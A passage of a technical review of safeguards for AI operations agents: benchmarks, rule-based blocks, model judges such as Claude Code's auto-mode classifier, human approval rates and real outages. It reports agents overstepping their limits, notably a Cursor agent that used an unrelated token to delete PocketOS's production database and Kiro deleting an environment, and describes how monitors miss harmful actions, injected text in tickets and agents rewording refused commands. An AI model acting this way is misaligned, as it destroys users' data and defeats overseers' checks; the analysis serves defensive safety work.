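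### Newer tests of STRATUS and of diagnosis

SREGym is a newer benchmark from a group that includes several of STRATUS's developers. They now consider AIOpsLab and ITBench too simple, because both mostly inject a single application fault into an otherwise quiet system. SREGym's 90 problems include hardware and operating-system faults, simultaneous failures and unrelated disturbances that can distract an agent.

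Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures, depending on the agent and the model. They did much worse on faults below the application layer. Even the best combination left more than a fifth unrepaired, so agents with 2026 models still need a way to recover from failed attempts.

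Diagnosis also remains difficult. ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench, tests whether models can find the cause of a Kubernetes incident. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test does not involve repairs, but an agent that misidentifies the cause will try more wrong mitigations, and each one affects the live system until the undo is complete.

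### How many operations can be undone

Nobody appears to have measured what share of real infrastructure operations proved reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio for a task, calculated before the task begins from the tools it uses. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that such a ratio can only be a starting point, because whether the same operation could be reversed depended on what others did afterwards.

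The closest thing to a count comes from Waghmare and Sufi, who list 536 tools that AI agents can call and label 203 of them as changing something.

| Label | Tools | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly restorable | 31 | 15% |
| Can be compensated at a known cost | 18 | 9% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 19% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 57% |

These are draft judgements made with AI assistance, not results of trying to undo the tools' effects. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 labels, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with about half. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, he rated the tool as harder to reverse than the register did. The register covers payments, web browsers and files as well as infrastructure. By comparison, *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that a single large cloud provider offers 23,284 operations. A count of tools also doesn't reflect how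 often agents use each one, and the Kubernetes settings that STRATUS mostly changes are probably easier to restore than the average tool's effects.

There is also little research on undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could reverse effects outside the agent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that lists STRATUS among its examples of rollback, found that the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from software repositories and test systems.

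An agent also has to know what it has done before it can undo it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting an operation succeed and then dropping the confirmation. Two small language models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, but without the confirmation they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise solve. Simply retrying repeated the operation's effect in 53.3% of trials, for instance by charging a customer twice.

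An undo stack has the same weakness if it records a command only after the confirmation arrives. A command can then change the system without appearing in the stack, so the undo agent skips it and reports that nothing is left to reverse. Recording the command before sending it avoids this, provided the undo agent then checks whether the command ran. The stack must also survive an agent crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that many systems with reversible actions keep the recovery record inside the running program that wrote it. If that program stops halfway through a transaction, the live system stays in one of the intermediate states that transactional no-regression does not cover.

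## Fixed rules, model judges and human approval in deployed agents

STRATUS limits harm by undoing it, while commercial agents rely more on fixed rules, a second language model or a person's approval to stop a bad command before it runs. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent uses rules and approval. It investigates alerts on Microsoft's cloud and can perform almost any operation in Azure's command-line tool, from restarting a web app to resizing a virtual machine.

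### Permissions, blocked commands and run modes

The agent acts through its own account, which has read-only access by default. Customers can give it write access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and Microsoft recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. Narrow access limits which resources a wrong command can affect, regardless of why the agent proposed it. An access token that was far too broad contributed to the outage at the software company PocketOS, which the next section covers.

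Regardless of permissions, the agent never runs a delete or remove command and refers the user to Azure's web portal instead. It also refuses every command for Key Vault, the service in which customers keep passwords and encryption keys. Before it changes a resource, it checks for a management lock, which an administrator can use to make the resource read-only. It also checks that subscription identifiers have the right format, which can catch a typing error but not a valid identifier for the wrong subscription.

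Microsoft's *Run modes* explains when the agent needs approval. In review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends an email to customers without approval unless the operator has added another control. If the agent lacks permission for a change, it asks a user for temporary access, even in autonomous mode.

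Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a class of alerts, starts in autonomous mode. The agent itself defaults to review mode, but that setting applies only when a plan has no mode of its own. A customer who accepts every default therefore gets autonomous mode, against Microsoft's advice for production.

The agent can also investigate systems in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* again lists run modes and access policies as the controls there.

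### A delete and a scale-down

Two commands with invented names show how far such rules go:

- `az webapp delete --resource-group shop --name checkout-old`
- `az containerapp update --resource-group shop --name checkout --min-replicas 4 --max-replicas 4`

The agent refuses the first because it is a delete command. If "checkout-old" is an app that nobody has used for a year, this is a false block, but it does little harm because someone can delete the app in the portal the next morning.

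The second command sets the number of running copies of the checkout service to four. Suppose ten copies are running, each can handle 100 requests per second, and 700 requests arrive every second. Four copies can handle only 400, so 300 requests per second fail or pile up. The agent has permission to update the service, nobody has locked it, and the command contains no forbidden word, so in autonomous mode the command runs. At three in the morning, with 150 requests per second, the same command would save money without causing harm.

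The rules check the name of the operation, but the harm depends on the traffic when the command runs. A lock on the checkout service would have stopped the scale-down, but it would also stop the agent from adding copies when traffic rises. The operator could instead write a rule that checks the current load and blocks scaling below eight copies at 700 requests per second. That would work for this command, but the operator would need a similar rule for every other way of removing capacity, such as moving the service to smaller machines.

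Fixed rules still have advantages over model judges and human approval. They run almost instantly, they give the same result each time for the same action, and an engineer can read them in advance. The model's explanation for an action also cannot change the result.

### Gates around a scripted agent

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested several gates together in a simulator. The gates examine each command the agent proposes and can block it, turn it into something harmless such as a dry run, or escalate it. The study covered five incidents and nine versions of the agent in 2,250 runs. Compared with having no gates, using all of them reduced the blast-radius score from 0.736 to 0.145 but increased the number of steps to mitigation from 2.4 to 4.7.

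A script replaced the language model that plans the response, so any difference between versions came from the gates. The comparison therefore leaves out how a real model reacts to a refusal. It may find a safer action or reword the old one until it passes.

Much of the harm in the simulator came from manipulated inputs, meaning text written into tickets or logs to steer the agent. The agent without gates acted on such text in 64% of cases, and the fully gated one never did. Gates that checked only policy and command format still let 4% through. The lower blast radius is therefore good evidence that gates protect against manipulation, but much weaker evidence that they catch the agent's own mistakes, such as the scale-down.

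The extra steps can be worth taking. Suppose the gates reduced the chance of harm in the worked decision by the same 80%, from 5% to 1%, and every harmful action they stopped had no effect. The expected loss of acting would fall from 9.8 to about 5.5, before adding the loss from the delay. The gates would therefore lower the total expected loss as long as the 2.3 extra steps took less than about five minutes in total.

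### A judge that reads the system first

A language model can act as an external assessor by reading a proposed action and rating its risk. But if it reads only the command, it has no more information about current traffic than a fixed rule has. *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) addresses this with an evaluator that examines the system before rating an action.

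In one example, a user asks an agent to stop the five programs that use the most processor time. The agent issues a command to list the running programs, then commands to stop five of them. The evaluator runs the first command for real because it changes nothing. A language model then simulates the remaining commands, using the real list to predict their results. Without that list, the model would make up programs and assess the danger of stopping them.

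Another prompt turns all this into a *risk description*, which covers what the request left unclear, what could go wrong and which actions could cause it. A final prompt rates the likelihood and severity of harm. The evaluator flags the sequence if mild harm is likely or severe harm is at least possible.

The same design could have caught the scale-down, since two read-only queries would have returned the request rate and the number of copies. But it treats all reads as safe, and Lin and Milani Fard note that a query can expose passwords. During an outage, a heavy query can also slow down an already overloaded database.

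They tested the judge on R-Judge, a public benchmark with 162 recorded cases, each either safe or unsafe.

| Risk description | Judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 54.9% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 73.5% |
| Written by people | GPT-3.5 | 75.3% |
| Written by people | GPT-4 | 78.4% |

A judge with no risk description did little better than guessing. Judges given GPT-4's descriptions did almost as well as those given human ones, with a difference of three cases out of 162. Lin and Milani Fard claim in their abstract that the read-only queries help, but none of the experiment's runs included them, because the tested part of the program could not yet use their results. The accuracies also do not separate false passes from false blocks. Newer models would probably do better.

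### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, which many programmers use, a second model called the classifier decides whether a command runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the classifier's false passes and false blocks separately.

The classifier reviews every action except read-only commands and edits to files inside the project, which programmers can usually restore from version control. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, because that could contain text from an attacker.

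The drawback is that the classifier has little information about the state of the system. If an agent cancels a job because a query showed that the job belonged to the user, the classifier is given the cancellation but not the query result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added some of the missing information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, the classifier now receives the project's current status. This is a narrow version of the read-only query Lin and Milani Fard proposed.

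The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | False passes, 52 real overreaching actions | False passes, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

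These are the company's figures for its own product, and they concern coding rather than outages. With only 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through more harmful actions. This is reasonable for coding, because false passes are rare and the agent tries something else after a refusal. In an outage, however, a false block may mean waiting for an engineer. With the costs from the worked decision and these error rates, the two stages together have a lower average loss than the strict first stage alone only when fewer than about 7% of proposals are harmful. An operator therefore needs to know how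 often the agent proposes something harmful before tuning the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Consent is harder to judge in on-call work because an alert at 03:47 comes without a user request, so the classifier could compare the restart only with what the operator wrote in advance.

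Auto mode passes the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a request in an unattended run then waits until someone opens the session and answers. During an outage, the agent would also have to page someone.

### Ambiguous requests to restart a service

An independent test came closer to operations work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests, such as to restart the unhealthy services or cancel old jobs. Each request covered some targets but not others with similar names. An action counted as unsafe if it touched a target the request did not cover.

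The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). More than a third of the actions were of kinds that the classifier does not review, which was part of the problem, but the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review.

Ji and colleagues stress that the 81.0% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A language model also labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 labels. The test measures how auto mode performs on its hardest cases. Some of those may well arise during an outage, since engineers in a hurry write vague requests and services often have similar names.

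For service restarts, auto mode allowed three of four unsafe actions and blocked 13 of 40 safe ones. Four unsafe actions are too few to estimate the false-pass rate reliably, but the 13 false blocks are a concern for anyone who wants an agent to act quickly. Across all tasks, the classifier was also stricter in high-impact environments such as production, where it blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% elsewhere. It still allowed 74.7% of unsafe actions in those environments, compared with 88.1% elsewhere.

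Ji and colleagues credit auto mode with raising the share of restart tasks that ended safely and successfully from 43.8% to 59.4%, or from 14 tasks to 19. But the classifier stopped only one unsafe restart, so most of the improvement must have another explanation, such as chance differences between the two sets of runs.

### Judging the effects instead of the text

Even a very good reviewer cannot judge a command whose effects depend on something they haven't read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" removes, which could be the old build files or the source code and its entire history.

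CAPER runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated container with no network access, and hides the output from the agent. A program condenses the trace of everything the command did into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data. A language model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves the command, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the container and tells the agent why.

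Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin. The two tasks in each pair have the same request and command, but in the dangerous one, a hidden part of the tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. They gave the same judge different information in each run.

| Information for the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 71.6% | – |
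| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same dialogue, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects, no dialogue | 1.0% | 0% |

Predicting the effects prevented as much harm as observing them, but the judge still treated the predictions as uncertain and kept blocking harmless commands. In the first section's example of 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are harmless, a false-block rate of 61.8% would stop 587 harmless proposals, compared with about 10 at 1.0%. Lin and Milani Fard's evaluator may have the same problem, because it also relies on a model's prediction for every command that changes something.

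The other methods did poorly on these tasks. With a checker based mainly on fixed rules, 69.6% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, hardly fewer than with no judge. With Claude Code's own classifier, 62.7% did, and replacing that classifier with CAPER cut the figure to 6.9%. The danger in these tasks is not visible in the command alone, so they favour a system that observes effects. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with 14.8% for the classifier and 10.0% for CAPER.

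Good evidence doesn't make up for a weak judge model. When Wu and colleagues used a less capable model as the judge, giving it the observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Another test used YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what has changed and leaves it to undo its own mistakes. The agent reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of all the tasks still ended in harm. This supports STRATUS's choice to use a separate score to decide when to undo an attempt.

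CAPER adds only a few seconds per command, most of which the judge spends reading. But its sandbox is a problem for live systems. A scale-down takes effect in the cloud provider's systems, outside any container, so restoring the container would not bring back the removed copies of the service. CAPER blocks network access for this reason, so a test run of the scale-down would show only an attempted connection to Azure, not the effect on the checkout service. To judge such commands, a model would need a digital twin like GuardedAct's to predict their effects, and its judgments could be no more accurate than the twin.

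### How often people approve harmful requests

The remaining safeguard is a person who selects Approve or Deny. Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. A high approval rate does not by itself show whether people are paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 out of 100 requests were harmless. Testing their attention requires showing them a harmful request.

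Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know which part of their behaviour the study was measuring. Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

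Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would hardly have helped, because testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Dai and colleagues' outcome predictors may share mistakes in the same way.

The study is limited as evidence about outages because its testers had no stake in the systems they were working on. An engineer who could take down her own company's checkout would probably read requests more carefully, and she may see one in a night rather than fifty. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and the results omit how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked in the same sessions.

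Reviewers were much more attentive in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's requests approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task (96 of 238). Each of them saw seven such requests, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one. People may spot harmful requests more easily when they come up often. If so, human approval would work less well in production, where most proposals should be harmless.

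The same experiment let some participants write their own rules for what the agent could do without asking. In the initial sample of 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed requests. When their rules sent them an overreaching action to review, they approved it 66.8% of the time. This last result is exploratory and covers only actions that their rules had not already settled, so the rules did not necessarily make them less careful.

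People also stop reviewing altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share was over 40% by around 750 sessions. Some of this trust is justified, since experienced users know which tasks the agent handles well.

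*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a person who sees only `make clean && make` has the same difficulty as CAPER's judge without its report.

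### Context that only the engineer has

The main argument for human approval is that a person may know something the system doesn't. In an example incident from Microsoft, memory on a production service has reached 94% at 03:47. The agent finds no recent deployment, recalls that a restart fixed a similar problem, and asks for permission to restart the service. All the evidence in the request supports the restart, but an engineer might know that the month's invoices are running on that service until 04:15 and that a restart would lose half of them. If nobody has recorded this, no classifier or simulation can take it into account.

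Anthropic's experiment does not test this advantage. Its commands were clearly dangerous, so spotting them required attention but no special knowledge, and the testers had no past experience with the system to draw on. None of the measurements above covers commands that look harmless to everyone except someone who knows the service. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, despite its testers' poor results.

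Whether engineers use their knowledge probably depends on what they have to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of requests for single actions. Part of the gap must be due to taste, since users can reject harmless plans. Still, it suggests that people engage with a description of what the agent is trying to achieve. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. A request to restart the service could include the purpose of the restart, whether it can be undone, and how many requests the service is handling.

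Careless approval can be worse than no approval. Suppose that in the worked decision the agent waits 12 minutes for the engineer and then runs its proposal if she approves. With a 5% chance of harm and an engineer who catches 13.6% of harmful proposals, the expected loss is about 19.5, compared with 9.8 if the agent acts at once and 14 if the engineer chooses the fix herself. The loss is higher because customers wait for the engineer and still face most of the risk of the agent acting alone.

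People who approve nearly everything will consistently approve harmful actions too, which is a problem for Microsoft's advice on moving from review to autonomous mode. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switching the kinds of action that people consistently approve. A better guide is whether the actions succeeded, which the agent's log records. If ten restarts in four weeks all went well, the chance of a restart causing harm could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that it is below 8.5%, the threshold for acting in the worked decision, a team would need 34 harmless restarts in a row under comparable conditions.

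## Outages in which the check was absent, stale or broken

The error rates in the previous section come from tests, in which researchers know which actions are harmful. Reports on real outages describe in detail how a particular harmful action got past whatever should have stopped it, but they don't give error rates. In two of the four events below, an AI agent reportedly chose the action. No AI proposed the actions in the AWS outage of October 2025 or the Facebook outage of October 2021, but both are relevant because the operators explained how their checks failed, and a wrapper around an AI agent could fail in the same way.

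| Event | What ran | What the check examined | Why the action went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An agent deleted a production volume | Whether the access token was valid | The token was valid |
| Amazon, December 2025 | An agent reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Whether the engineer's role had permission | The role had too many permissions |
| AWS, October 2025 | A program applied an old list of network addresses | Whether the list was newer than the one in use | The result of the check was out of date |
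| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres | Whether the command was a mistake | The checking tool had a bug |

These events became public for reasons that have little to do with how often checks fail. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. The founder of PocketOS described his case in a post that had more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The December event at Amazon became public when people familiar with it talked to a newspaper. Operators seldom publish reports of commands that a check stopped.

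Four outages cannot show how often checks fail or how many harmful actions they have stopped. Suppose one company's check stops 999 of 1,000 harmful commands in a year, and another company's check stops one of two. Each company has one outage, so the public record looks the same, although the first check catches 99.9% of harmful commands and the second catches 50%. Outages are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a test should include.

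### PocketOS: a valid token was enough

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. It kept its database on a volume, or virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is the founder's account of how an agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent was working in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before they reach customers. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a one-line deletion request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which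 was stored on that volume, along with its backups.

Railway's API checked only that the token was valid, then deleted the volume immediately without requiring confirmation. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the API treated the request like one from any deployment script.

A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, only an administrator could make a destructive change there, and they had to pass two-factor authentication if their account used it. Railway also emailed the administrators about the scheduled deletion. The agent encountered none of these checks because they were built into the dashboard rather than the deletion operation itself.

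The earlier post also includes simplified code for deleting a volume. The code applies the delay only if the request specifies it and identifies both the user and the change it belongs to. If any of these is missing, the code deletes the volume at once. It is unclear whether the agent's request went through this code, but the default is risky because an incomplete request leads to immediate deletion, which is less reversible. A safer default would delay every deletion unless someone explicitly asked for an immediate one.

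### An identifier that did not name the environment

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion because the model generated it afterwards, and Crane's post contains no log of the agent's earlier commands that could confirm it.

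The request is better evidence of how easy the mistake was, because it identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and does not name the environment. An engineer or a model judge who read only the request would have known that it deleted something, but not that the volume was in production. A read-only query for the volume's environment could have shown this before the deletion.

The agent also had written instructions, including one, quoted in its explanation, that prohibited destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits. Bilal and colleagues also argue for keeping policy outside the prompt.

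An enforced rule also has to be somewhere that covers every program that can send the request, such as in the API. The agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose program for contacting web services, so a wrapper that blocked the delete command in Railway's command-line tool would not have blocked it.

### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. His account and Railway's differ on three points.

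| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full powers, and nothing warned him of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them | Railway also kept offsite copies, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Recovery | No answer from Railway after 30 hours, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy | Railway recovered the database with all its data |

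Leib reports that Crane also confirmed the recovery. Crane's claim that the loss was permanent was therefore wrong, though he could not have known that when he wrote it. In the meantime, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. PocketOS spent the day helping these customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Both accounts of the token are partly right. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway has narrower tokens that can restrict access to one workspace, project or environment, but as Abdelwahab describes them, they don't limit which operations a token can perform. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains in production, even the narrowest one might have been able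 to delete the production volume. Preventing that would require a token that can only change domains.

### The delay that Railway added

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had almost two days left to cancel the deletion.

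The case also shows a problem with scoring reversibility by type of action, as GuardedAct does. Deleting a volume was reversible through the dashboard but, as far as a customer could tell, irreversible through the API. A single score for "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of these routes, so an assessor needs to know which one the command will take.

A delay protects the data only if someone notices the deletion in time. Someone almost certainly would if customers used the database all day. But the agent acted on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. If it had deleted an archive that an accountant opens once a month, people might have noticed too late, unless an administrator had read the email over the weekend. The delay may not prevent an outage either. Railway says that cancelling a deletion starts a change that restores the volume, which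 suggests that services cannot use the volume until it is restored.

### Amazon and Kiro: two explanations of one interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at AWS. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption.

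*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* also reports that, according to employees, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such a change, but these engineers did not.

Amazon disputes the cause, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the event was brief, without giving a length, and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon calls entirely false.

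Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro made the change, and Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, so the two accounts are compatible on the point that matters most for a wrapper. They differ mainly on whether to blame the agent for choosing the action or the access controls for allowing it. A permission check examines who is acting but not whether deleting an environment is a sensible way to change it, and most of Yang and colleagues' prototype agents failed at a similar job.

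Neither account establishes whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. If the engineer approved Kiro's request, the human check failed, and one remedy could be a more informative request. If the engineer had switched the requests off, there was no such check, and one remedy could be to make them compulsory. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second person in both cases.

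In a March 2026 incident on Amazon's retail site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to Amazon. The engineer had a chance to check the advice before acting on it, as human approval requires, but that helps little if the engineer has no sign that the advice is out of date. A proposal could list the date of each document it relies on. A recent date would not prove that a page is correct, but the dates would show the engineer which claims to verify.

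Amazon has updated its internal guidance since then. The company says that none of the site's recent outages involved AI-written code and that only this one involved an AI tool. However, Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, that reference was deleted before the meeting at which staff were to discuss the outages.

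### AWS: a check that expired before the action

AWS's outage in October 2025 is a clear example of a stale check, and AWS itself uses the word "stale" in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates its name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers.

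AWS updates these DNS records automatically because it has hundreds of thousands of them. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) and how much traffic each load balancer should receive. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that one failure cannot stop all updates. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in use.

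The table gives the order of events. The plan numbers are only illustrative.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Another Enactor | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 and starts work | | 109 |
| 2 | Falls behind while the Planner writes many new plans | | 109 or newer |
| 3 | Is still working through its list | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
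| 4 | Applies plan 110 to the main endpoint | Begins to clean up old plans | 110 |
| 5 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |

The check in step 1 gave the right answer, but that answer was wrong by step 4, and the Enactor did not repeat the check. When the clean-up deleted plan 110, all the addresses for the main endpoint disappeared, and programs could no longer connect to it.

Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained the delay in a conference talk (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). An Enactor must hold a lock to change an endpoint, and if another Enactor has the lock, it waits and tries again. Usually the waiting is spread evenly, but this time one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. The developers had expected that an Enactor might sometimes apply a slightly older plan, which would do no harm because a newer one would soon replace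 it, but not that it would apply a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

The clean-up relied on a similar assumption. According to AWS, it chose which plans to delete by their age. Age is a good proxy for whether a plan is still in use, unless a delayed Enactor has reapplied an old one. Checking at the moment of deletion whether the plan was live would have prevented the outage, even with the stale check in place.

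### Tying the check to the write

The Enactors already had a way to check a condition at the moment they applied a change. According to Howard, every batch of changes began with an instruction that succeeded only if the Enactor still held the lock, and Amazon's DNS service rejected the whole batch if that instruction failed. The lock check was therefore always current when a change took effect, but the result of the age check could be many plans out of date.

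The same method could protect the check of the plan's age. The Enactor would record which plan was in use when it made the check, and the DNS service would accept the change only if that plan was still in use. In the table, the delayed Enactor's change in step 4 would fail because plan 145 had replaced the plan that the Enactor checked against.

A wrapper for an AI agent could attach such conditions to the commands it approves. For example, if it approves a change to a service's settings after checking version 12, it can make the command valid only for that version. The command will then fail if an engineer has saved version 13 in the meantime. This works only for conditions that the system can compare when it makes the change. The scale-down in the previous section was harmful because of the traffic, which has no version number. For that command, the wrapper can only check the traffic again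 immediately before the command runs, which leaves less time for the traffic to change but doesn't rule it out.

### A rollback record that blocked the repair

An empty DNS record would normally have caused only a short outage, because the Enactors keep applying new plans and the next one should have restored the addresses. But whenever an Enactor switched to a new plan, it also had to update a rollback record that pointed to the previous plan, so that an engineer could quickly go back to it. After the deletion there was no previous plan to point to, and every update failed because the program could not handle that case.

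Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and many of their tools did not work because they relied on a working Enactor. DynamoDB was unavailable to most programs in the region from 11:48 p.m. until between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m. Problems in other services continued until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it looked for the cause. Howard's team had a fix by October 22 and deployed it in every region by October 28. To test the fix, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a program check every possible order of events. Howard doubts that ordinary tests would have found the fault, because they could run a million times without producing the timing that triggers it.

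The model showed that the original design was correct and that the code had gradually departed from it. A formal model made at the beginning might therefore not have prevented the outage. A proof that a wrapper's design is safe, like STRATUS's proof of no-regression, likewise covers the running program only while the program matches the design.

### Health checks that removed healthy machines

Later the same morning, another automatic check made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers regularly test their machines and stop sending traffic to any that fail. Because of a backlog, new machines entered service before they had received their network settings. They failed some tests and passed others, although AWS says they were healthy. Repeatedly removing and restoring them overloaded the testing system, which began to take whole locations out of service. Engineers ended the errors at 9:36 a.m.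 by turning off the automatic removal.

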